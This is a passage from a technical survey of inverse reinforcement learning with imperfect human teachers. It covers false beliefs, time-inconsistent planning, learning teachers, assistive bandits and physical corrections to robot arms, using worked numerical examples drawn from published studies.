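Some teachers have false beliefs about how the world works. Others have accurate beliefs but plan badly, for example by looking only a few steps ahead. Both kinds of teacher can give smooth, deliberate demonstrations, so a learner that discounts failed runs or jerky movements would not discount theirs.

### The bridge and the detour

Suppose a teacher is teaching a delivery robot how to get a parcel across a river. Delivering the parcel earns 10 units of reward. The direct route is a bridge that fails 5 per cent of the time, and when it fails the parcel doesn't arrive. A detour always works but reduces the reward by 3. The expected reward is therefore 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for the bridge and 7 for the detour. The teacher is new to the town and believes the bridge fails half the time, which would make its expected reward only 5, so she takes the detour.

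A learner that assumes the teacher knows the true failure rate has to explain why she chose an expected reward of 7 over one of 9.5. If the reward function has a term for the detour itself, the learner can wrongly infer that she values the detour at 2.5 units or more. Two other explanations fit equally well. She may count a failed delivery as a loss of at least 50 units, or she may value arrival at 60 or more, which would make it worth giving up 3 units to avoid a 5 per cent risk.

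The robot makes a different mistake under each explanation. If it infers that she values riverside paths at 2.5, it will take one in a town with no bridge, even when a direct road is 2 units better. If it infers that failure carries a penalty of 50, it will sacrifice up to 0.6 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of failure, when by her values it should sacrifice no more than 0.1.

Allowing for noise does not remove the error. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, given her own beliefs, she takes the detour 88 per cent of the time. Someone with the same values and correct beliefs would take it 8 per cent of the time. A learner that knows everything except her false belief fits a liking of 4.5, which is her error about the bridge (45 percentage points) times the 10 units at stake. More trips only confirm this figure. (Hong and colleagues derive general error bounds for false beliefs about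 dynamics and for short-sightedness.)

Lowering the assumed $\beta$ makes this error worse, even though it is the cautious choice with a clumsy teacher. With the reward for arrival fixed at 10 and the detour's penalty at 3, the fitted liking is $2.5 + 2/\hat\beta$, so halving $\hat\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises it from 4.5 to 6.5. It rises because a less reliable teacher would need a stronger preference to choose the detour so consistently.

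### Ignorance and temptation

One remedy is to model the teacher's mistakes explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) keeps the Boltzmann noise and adds two systematic departures from good planning. The first is ignorance, meaning that the teacher's beliefs about facts such as whether a restaurant is open may be badly wrong. These beliefs form a probability distribution, which the teacher updates by Bayes' rule after each observation.

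The second is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ per day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, because the discounted value of the 110 is only 55. The same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are 3.44 and 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the 100.

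Such a person acts differently depending on whether they foresee the change of mind. Evans and colleagues call people who foresee it Sophisticated and people who don't Naive. In their example, Alice and Beth are choosing where to eat. Both prefer the Vegetarian Cafe to either of two Donut Stores, and the shortest route to the cafe passes one of the stores.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two come to behave differently. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 19, with $k = 1$ per minute. The nearer donut shop is 4 minutes away and the other is 5. The cafe is 7 minutes away by the short route, which passes the second shop, and 8 minutes away by a longer route. At the start, the cafe by the short route has a discounted value of 19/8 = 2.38 and the nearest donut 10/5 = 2. Alice, who is Naive, sets off for the cafe by the short route. When she is one minute from the second shop,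 its donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe 19/4 = 4.75, so she stops for the donut. Beth, who is Sophisticated, predicts that she would also stop there if she took the short route, and that donut is worth only 10/6 = 1.67 to her now. The cafe by the long route is worth 19/9 = 2.11, more than either donut, so she goes that way.

A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot explain either walk well. If Alice had wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the cafe, she would have gone in. Evans and colleagues' learner uses Bayesian inference over a grid of values to jointly estimate the teacher's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting). From Alice's walk, it concludes that either she is very noisy or she is Naive and values the cafe only slightly more than a donut. With the numbers above, the cafe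 would have to be worth between 16 and 20.

If the long route passes a Noodle Shop that is closed, Beth may have mistakenly thought it was open, like the walker in Steinhardt and Evans's closed café example. The learner then gives high probability to the combination of a strong taste for noodles and this false belief. If she knew the shop was closed, the learner can't infer from her walk how much she likes noodles.

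In one example, a person chooses a donut twice and the cafe once over three episodes. A model that assumes the person is consistent over time infers that they prefer donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. A model that allows for time inconsistency assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because they took a roundabout route there that makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation.

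Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgments. Of 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe, most rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the walker, wrote their own explanations, which matched the model's three most probable ones for each walk. These explanations mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than time inconsistency. In the three-episode case, 27 of 50 people inferred a preference for the cafe, which could easily be chance. Agreement with human judges also doesn't establish that the inferred preferences are right, since the walkers were invented and the judges may share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

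### Finding out what a teacher believes

In the restaurant example, the learner knew in advance which few facts the teacher might be wrong about. But someone new to a machine may be wrong about its whole behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates the teacher's beliefs about the transition dynamics by having the learner watch the teacher do tasks whose rewards the learner already knows.

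In the bridge example, known rewards help the learner infer what the teacher believes. Suppose the learner can set the reward for arriving, and the detour still lowers the total reward by 3. Someone who believes the bridge fails with probability $q$ takes the detour when $q$ times the arrival reward exceeds 3. If the teacher crosses the bridge when the arrival reward is 5 and takes the detour when it is 7, then $q$ lies between 3/7 and 3/5, or about 43 and 60 per cent. The learner can use this estimate of her belief in later tasks to infer what she wants.

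Reddy and colleagues do the same with whole trajectories. Let $R_i$ be the known reward in task $i$, and $\hat T$ the believed dynamics. Their method looks for the $\hat T$ that makes the teacher's actions most probable:

$$\min_{\hat T,\, Q_1, \dots, Q_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

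Here $\pi_i$ and $V_i$ are the soft policy and value function that follow from $Q_i$, as in maximum causal entropy. The constraint ties all the tasks to one set of beliefs. With a single task the method can fail completely, because any action makes sense to someone who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. In some tests they also assume that the effect the teacher expects from each action is the real effect of some action, possibly a different one, as when a person mixes up the buttons.

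They first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, using 1,000 demonstrations of each known task from a simulated teacher whose four direction buttons were scrambled. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the teacher's rewards when it used the real dynamics, but learned them accurately when it used the teacher's estimated beliefs about the dynamics instead. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

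In a second simulation, the teacher steered a point with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration, but believed that the keys controlled its velocity and that there was no inertia. This teacher overshot the target, oscillated around it or left the screen. The method correctly inferred the teacher's false beliefs about the physics.

To see whether real people have such beliefs, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The participants practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The researchers used the method to compare 100 settings of the game's physics and found that people's actions made more sense in a slower game than in the real one. To help, the computer worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired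 whichever thruster would bring the real craft closest to that result.

Players succeeded significantly more often with this help and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Even without help, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42, but their understanding of the physics at only 4.58, which is consistent with knowing the goal but misjudging how the machine behaves.

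The study did not infer rewards from the human players, and its success does not prove that they held false beliefs. Slow reactions might produce the same key presses. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, so it may simply have made the game easier. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Whether people believe the simpler physics or only plan with it may not matter for inferring a reward, provided that they plan with the same version in the new task.

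### Eight ways to plan badly

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of bad planning within one framework. It starts from the Bellman equation, which a planner can apply repeatedly as an update until the values settle:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big).$$

They changed one part of the update at a time, so that each change produced a different bias.

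| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | a soft maximum with parameter $\beta$ replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | the teacher raises each transition probability to the power $n$ and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | the teacher multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega \times \text{value of the outcome}}$ and rescales |
| Prospect bias | the teacher feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with losses weighted by $c$ |
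| Extremal | the teacher cares about the most intense reward on the way instead of the sum |
| Myopic discounting | a lower $\gamma$ |
| Myopic value iteration | the teacher applies only $h$ updates and ignores everything later |
| Hyperbolic discounting | the teacher divides reward plus future value by a factor that grows with future value |

The woman at the bridge fits two of these rows. A teacher with $n = 0$ gives every possible outcome the same chance, and so judges a 5 per cent risk to be 50 per cent. A pessimist with $\omega = -0.29$ also judges it to be 50 per cent when success is worth 10. The two teachers make the same choice here, but on a bridge that really fails half the time, the first would still expect failure half the time, while the pessimist would expect it 95 per cent of the time.

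Chan and colleagues simulated biased teachers because researchers can't find a volunteer with exactly one bias or know a volunteer's true reward. The first environment was a set of 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The second was a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with a hole and two prizes of unknown value. The third was a driving simulator in which a car merges into a lane between two slower cars. In the first two, the learner used exact Bayesian inference, which removes errors due to the algorithm. The researchers measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward, so lower is better.

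### The cost of assuming rationality

When the learner treated every teacher as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, its inferences were much worse than with the correct model. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases when the learner modelled each one correctly. Chan and colleagues found that in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

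In the ice grid, for example, a teacher who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small prize nearby because the large one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the teacher plans far ahead treats this choice as evidence that the small prize is worth nearly as much as the large one.

Some of the damage may come from the fixed $\beta$ of 10, since fitting $\beta$ helped with some biases in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. Chan and colleagues didn't test a fitted value, so their comparison shows the damage from a standard default $\beta$ more clearly than the damage from the Boltzmann form itself.

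An approximate model of the bias often recovered much of the loss. A learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, was better than ignoring myopia. Most methods assume the type of bias in advance, but Shah and colleagues and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) try to learn from data how behaviour depends on reward.

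### Why a biased teacher can reveal more

When the learner had the correct model of the teacher, it learned more from some biased teachers than from a perfectly rational one. In the random problems, with 30 steps of behaviour, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except the prospect bias. Optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ was best, followed by a belief that outcomes are close to evenly random ($n = 0.1$) and Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$. These are the best of many settings, and extreme settings often made inference worse.

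A rational teacher may do the same thing under many different rewards. At the bridge, a teacher who knows the true risk crosses whenever arrival is worth less than 60, so a learner that sees her cross cannot infer whether arrival is worth 5 or 10. A teacher who believes that the bridge fails half the time crosses if arrival is worth 5 and takes the detour if it is worth 10. A learner that knows about her false belief can therefore distinguish the two values from a single trip.

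Chan and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much seeing a teacher's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward parameters. They prove that it can be zero for a rational teacher and as large as possible for a biased one. Their proof for Boltzmann noise uses a choice between an option worth $\theta$, a positive whole number, and an option worth nothing. A rational teacher always takes the first option, whatever the value of $\theta$, but a Boltzmann-rational one takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$.

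This result assumes that the learner sees the exact probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, a teacher makes the worse choice about once in 150 tries if $\theta = 5$ and once in 400 if $\theta = 6$, so a learner that sees only choices would need hundreds of them to tell these values apart. The proven advantage could be very small in a short session.

In a more practical driving experiment, the driver wanted to merge while keeping up speed, and the four candidate rewards differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards, which left the log loss at 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 for guessing. When they planned only three steps ahead, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.69, about the score of a learner that has narrowed four rewards down to two. A second inference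 method also found weights much closer to the true ones when the driver planned three steps ahead instead of seven. However, Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights, so the test shows what the data could support but not what the method would find unaided.

They suggest that people might even learn to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose. This depends on the learner having an accurate estimate of the planning horizon people actually use. It could also be dangerous outside a simulator, for example if a driver left the road to show that they value speed.

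### Teachers who improve while demonstrating

All of these models hold the teacher's bias fixed, but a newcomer will probably understand the machine better after an hour of demonstrating. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the teacher's beliefs don't change, which they consider reasonable for someone who has had some practice.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), the teacher starts without knowing what any action is worth and updates its estimates of these values after each demonstration. The learner models the teacher with one simulated student for every candidate reward. After each trajectory, it calculates what each student would have experienced in that trajectory, updates the student, and checks how well the student's new policy predicts the teacher's next trajectory.

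Changes in behaviour can reveal a preference even when single actions can't. Suppose one button is meant to give an apple and the other a banana, but a fault swaps the result with probability $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the buttons make no difference, so a teacher who understands the machine chooses at random and reveals nothing. A beginner who gets a banana from the first button and switches to the other, mistakenly thinking it is more likely to give an apple, probably prefers apples.

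Giles and Chan then used a grid with 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4 per cent. When the teacher was still learning but the learner assumed a fixed Boltzmann policy, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. The reverse mistake, treating a teacher with a fixed policy as one who was still learning, was about as bad. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading, and Giles and Chan take this as support for the common procedure of letting teachers practise before recording starts.

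The learner could tolerate some error in its assumptions about how the teacher learned. The simulated teachers differed in a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far an update relies on the rewards that followed an action instead of on current estimates. For a teacher with $\lambda = 0.5$, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent when it assumed any value from 0 to 0.8. Whether an improving teacher reveals more than a fixed one depended on the noise, which is set by $\beta$. In the grid, the improving teacher could be more informative at $\beta = 2$, but the fixed one was at $\beta = 10$.

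Other methods infer the reward directly from how the demonstrator improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers an observer who has trajectories from a series of successively updated policies and looks for a reward that explains every update. This requires no competent demonstration, but it does require some knowledge of how the demonstrator turns experience into a better policy. That is largely unknown for real people, and Giles and Chan tested only simulated demonstrators.

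### Teachers who are still finding out what they want

People may also not know their own preferences yet. Someone rearranging a desk may try several layouts before finding out which is comfortable, and a robot that treats the first few as considered choices will learn the wrong preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem using the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The bandit is a row of levers, called arms, each of which gives rewards at its own unknown rate. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. The person then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the requests.

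Helping someone who knows the best arm but sometimes requests another by mistake is easy. The robot pulls the arm that the person has requested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. When the person is still learning, the same rule can leave the robot on a worse arm forever. For example, a newcomer might know what the detour is worth and find the bridge closed on her first visit. If she always picks whatever has gone best so far, she will never ask for the bridge again. The robot counts her requests and settles on the detour too, so she never gets the experience that would have changed her mind.

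A robot can do better by exploring on the person's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often asks for the arm with the best average so far, a robot can bring the average loss per round down to zero. The robot keeps trying every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the one she has requested most.

They then trained robots to help simulated people through 50 pulls of four arms, where each pull gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

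| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that paid, leaves one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising arms it is unsure about, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
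| Follows a near-optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The right model helped every learner except the near-optimal one. Chan and colleagues attribute that learner's small loss to the robot's imperfect training. The wrong model did harm in four of the five cases. A robot with an incorrect model of learning usually, but not always, did better than one that ignored learning. The person in the first row lost reward under every model except the right one.

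The second row supports the same conclusion as the biased drivers. Someone who abandons an arm after one failure plays badly alone and keeps losing at a constant rate. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last pull succeeded, so it can work out the arms' rewards and play the best possible strategy for the two of them. With the robot's help, this person lost 3.5 units compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided player. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) changes what the robot can observe, so that it learns the person's preferences among types of reward instead of among arms.

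Chan and colleagues call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, since its methods assume a person who has finished learning. If the person is still learning, how much their choices can reveal depends on how they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider two kinds of person. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. An observer who always guesses that the person's latest choice is the best one loses hardly more than the person does, but may never find out anything else. If someone takes the same option every time, no amount of watching would show whether they value only that option or are indifferent between all of them. A robot would need to know which is true if it had to act where that option wasn't available.

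The second kind of person makes Boltzmann choices using estimates that converge to the true values. Because this person still sometimes chooses inferior options, how often they choose each option shows how much they value it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, an observer can convert these frequencies into rewards with an average error that shrinks to zero. The bound on this error is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option, and it assumes that the observer knows $\beta$. It is still a conjecture that an observer can match the person's choice probabilities equally well.

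Neither result covers the woman at the bridge if she never revises her belief. She loses 2.5 units on every trip, so her average loss does not shrink, and her estimate of the bridge never approaches the truth.

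## Corrections by people who cannot make exactly the change they intend

Correcting a robot takes less skill than demonstrating a whole task, but a push on a jointed arm usually changes more than one thing. Someone who presses the arm down to bring a mug closer to the table may also tilt the mug or swing it towards a laptop, and the learner has to infer which change the person intended.

### From a push to new weights

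Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong reward. As in Jeon and colleagues' treatment of corrections, the push bends the robot's planned path $\xi_r$ into a preferred path $\xi_h$:

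$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h.$$

Here $U_h$ is the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other moments, $A^{-1}$ spreads its effect smoothly along the path, and $\mu$ sets the size of the bend. The method then applies the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2\big),$$

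where $\Phi$ adds up each feature along the path and $\lambda$ is the price of effort. Computing this probability exactly would mean considering every other path the person could have produced. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it by comparing the bent path with the planned one alone. With a bell-shaped prior of variance $\alpha$ around the initial weights, the best estimate after each push is

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big).$$

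The robot raises the weight on a feature if the push increases that feature and lowers it if the push reduces the feature. It then replans with the new weights and continues the task, so the person can see the effect and push again.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021, *Physical Interaction as Communication*) tested a robot with ten people who had technical backgrounds but had never used it. When the robot learned from their pushes instead of only giving way, people pushed with less force and for less time, and the robot did the task better. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the robot that only gave way, but did not find it more predictable. In each task the robot could adjust only one weight, so an accidental change to another feature could not teach it anything wrong.

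### A push that changes two features

Suppose the robot can adjust two weights, one for the mug's height above the table and one for its closeness to the laptop. The teacher wants the mug low and away from the laptop. The robot's weight for closeness is already right, but its weight for height doesn't yet reflect her preference. She pushes the arm down and accidentally moves the mug nearer the laptop too. With $\alpha = 1$ and invented feature values, the weights change as follows.

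| | Height | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Path after the push | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Teacher's weight | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Robot's weight before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| After one push | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| After two such pushes | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| After three such pushes | −0.9 | +0.1 |

The first push teaches the robot half of what it should learn about height, but also weakens its avoidance of the laptop. For example, suppose a detour reduces closeness to the laptop by 0.5 but adds a distance penalty of 0.2. Before the push, the robot takes the detour because the reduced closeness is worth 0.25, more than the penalty. After the push, it is worth only 0.15, so the robot goes straight. After three such pushes, the robot prefers paths that bring it closer to the laptop.

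Because the robot replans after each push, later pushes would not have exactly the same effect as the first. The teacher may also notice the mug drifting and push it back, but then she is correcting her own earlier corrections. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body by mistake. The robot soon learned to bring the cup closer to the person, who had to undo this in the second half of the task.

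### Changing one weight at a time

In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy, which Losey and colleagues set out in full. It assumes that the teacher means to change only one feature at a time. Ideally, the learner would calculate how changing each feature's weight would alter the planned path, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long while the arm is moving, so the method also assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The learner then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

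In the example, height changed by 0.3 and closeness to the laptop by 0.2, so the rule updates only the weight on height. After two pushes the weights are −0.6 and −0.5, the same as the teacher's. In Losey and colleagues' simulations, the rule reduced the average number of time steps at which a clumsy corrector had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56, but it made no difference with a perfect corrector.

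The rule works only if the intended change is larger than the accidental one. If the push had lowered the mug by 0.2 and moved it 0.3 nearer the laptop, the robot would have changed its laptop weight to −0.2 and learned nothing about height. Updating both weights would at least have moved the weight on height in the right direction. A teacher with very poor control could therefore do worse with the rule than without it.

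Losey and colleagues compared the two rules on a real robot arm with twelve people who had never used it, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weight on the cup's tilt was wrong as well. When both were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only height was wrong, updating one weight at a time kept the cup at a better angle but left the robot significantly further from the right height, perhaps because the robot learned nothing about height from pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it.

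In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. The rule did not significantly reduce how long or how hard they pushed. Participants had seen the desired path beforehand and knew which rule the robot was using, so the study tested whether they could carry out a correction, not whether they knew what to correct.

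### When no known reward explains the push

Both rules assume that the teacher is pushing because of a feature the robot already measures. If she pushes the mug away from her body and the robot measures only height and closeness to the laptop, it will attribute the push to whichever of those changed. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) try to detect such cases by estimating $\beta$ along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. They extend to demonstrations an idea they had proposed for physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018).

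The learner keeps a probability for every combination of reward weights $\theta$ with $\beta$, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each input. All weight vectors have length 1, so values of $\beta$ can be compared. If some reward explains the push well, the probability moves to that reward and a high $\beta$. If none does, the most probable $\beta$ is low whatever the weights. At $\beta = 0$, the push gives no information about the weights. A robot can then ignore the push, or stop and ask what the person meant.

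A small calculation shows how this limits the damage. Suppose the teacher can push the mug up, down, towards or away from the laptop, or towards or away from her body. The learner considers only two rewards, which are equally likely at the start. The first gives 1 for a push down and −1 for a push up. The second gives 1 for a push away from the laptop and −1 for a push towards it. All other pushes are worth 0, except that a push away from the body is worth 0.3 under the first reward because it also lowers the mug slightly.

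| Push | Probability that she wants the mug lower, with $\beta$ fixed at 3 | The same, with $\beta$ equally likely to be 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Away from her body | 70% | 56% |
| Down | 95% | 82% |

When the learner also estimates $\beta$, it learns much less from the push it cannot explain and a little less from a push it can explain.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with demonstrations of moving a cup to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. From a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available $\beta$. From a real person's demonstration of this, it inferred the right weights and a moderately high $\beta$. When a perfect simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature missing from the model, the robot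 spread probability almost evenly over all weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

They acknowledge that a robot may still explain an input fairly well with the wrong features and attribute the rest to slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible rewards grows, and only more input from the person can expose the error. A low $\beta$ could mean either that a feature is missing or that the teacher is very clumsy. If the robot ignores every push it can't explain, it may ignore much of what a beginner does. The method also doesn't protect against the accidental swing towards the laptop. A reward that favours low mugs near laptops explains that push very well, so the robot would infer the wrong reward with high confidence.

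### Options the teacher did not have

A learner that treats a push as a choice needs a list of the pushes the teacher could have made, and that list may be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

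Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the learner's list of the teacher's options by whether the teacher can choose the best of all the options, and by whether the list omits options the teacher has, includes options the teacher lacks, or does both. They drew lists at random in four simulated grids containing lava and ran 24 cases of each class. The simulated teacher always demonstrated the best route on its own list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the teacher's real options, so it is negative when the mistaken learner earns more.

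| Class | Is the best option open to the teacher? | Learner's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | leaves out some of the teacher's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | adds options the teacher lacks | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | adds options the teacher lacks | 0.23 |
| B3 | no | does both | 2.06 |

When the best option is open to the teacher, errors in the list do little harm on average. In class A2, for example, the learner wrongly believes that the teacher rejected some options, but she would have rejected them anyway because she had something better. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the teacher would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the lists turns a case of A1 into a case of A2 and reverses the sign of the regret, so the gains and losses cancel.

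The median regret was zero in every class, but the worst case was far higher in B3 (24.7) than in B2 (1.6) or A3 (1.2). Losses this large become possible when the teacher's choice is the worst option on the learner's list, because the learner then infers the opposite of what the teacher wants.

A novice with a robot arm can easily end up in one of the B classes, since novices often can't perform the best movement. Suppose a novice wants to keep the mug away from the laptop but can manage only two paths, one that holds the mug above the laptop for 4 seconds and one that holds it there for 6. She takes the 4-second path. The learner assumes $\beta = 1$ and considers two rewards, one that subtracts 1 unit for each second above the laptop and one that adds 1.

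| Paths on the learner's list (seconds above the laptop) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 4, 6 (her real options) | 7 to 1 that she wants to avoid the laptop |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 (class B2) | 7 to 1 that she wants to be above it |
| 0, 2, 4 (class B3) | 55 to 1 that she wants to be above it |

A designer could easily create the third list by including only sensible paths. Bobu and colleagues, for instance, approximated the possible demonstrations with 1,500 trajectories, each of which a planner had optimised for some set of weights. Such a sample contains few of the clumsy paths that a beginner was trying to avoid.

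Freedman and colleagues suggest making the learner's list too long rather than too short, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the example, adding the clumsy 6-second path reduces the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion from 55:1 to 7:1, so the learner still favours it. Their evidence also comes only from simulated demonstrations, mostly with random lists. They tested one plausible human bias, in which the teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner treated a lava-free route that ended elsewhere as one she had rejected, and the regret was 0.67.

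### When people intervene and when they don't

A person supervising a robot can also do nothing, and some learning algorithms treat that as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how far that assumption is justified. After a short tutorial, 60 people from a university community each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and corrected it when they saw fit. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. The arm headed for the right hole in 75 per cent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

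People did not correct 11 per cent of the bad robot's impending failures, compared with 3 per cent of the good robot's. They made unnecessary corrections in 10 per cent of the good robot's successful trials and 2 per cent of the bad robot's. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful, because an unnecessary correction still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task, whereas a missed one can teach it that a failure was right. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so a beginner's inaction is probably least reliable as evidence at the start.

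Wang and colleagues recommend more caution in treating inaction as approval when the robot is competent, but their figures make this advice doubtful. They report that 4 per cent of the bad robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 7 per cent of the good robot's. This is hard to reconcile with the error rates above and the number of failures in each group, which imply about a quarter for the bad robot and about 1 per cent for the good one.

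The robot's record also affected when people stepped in. When the robots took short, efficient paths, people stopped the good one with 14 per cent of its path left on average, and the bad one with 5 per cent left. Wang and colleagues had expected trust to make people wait longer with the good robot. They suggest that people held it to a higher standard and gave the bad robot the benefit of the doubt. A learner that treats an early push as a sign of a strong preference would therefore infer stronger preferences from corrections to the good robot than from corrections to the bad one, even though people had the same instructions. The statistical test of this difference in timing treated repeated trials by one person as independent, which may have exaggerated its significance.

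The same study gives some support to the effort term in Bajcsy and colleagues' model, since harder pushes tended to be slightly more precise. The correlation was weak in every condition.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make a weaker assumption, that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced but not necessarily close to the best. This is true of the push that brought the mug nearer the laptop. By the teacher's own weights, the planned path was worth −0.58 and the corrected path −0.50, because the gain in height outweighed the accidental move toward the laptop. The comparison supports only the conclusion that the corrected path is better overall, although a learner with no other evidence may still give some of the credit to the mug being nearer the laptop. Wang and Fitzgerald also try a stricter version of the assumption,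 which compares the two paths at 30 matching moments. It could be false for this teacher at the moments when the mug is closest to the laptop.

Some methods also draw comparisons from the robot's behaviour before the person pushes it. One version assumes that the person saw the behaviour get steadily worse, and another assumes that they saw it improve up to some point and then get worse. However, people differ in how long they wait, and in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) their first corrections came both early and late in the robot's movement.

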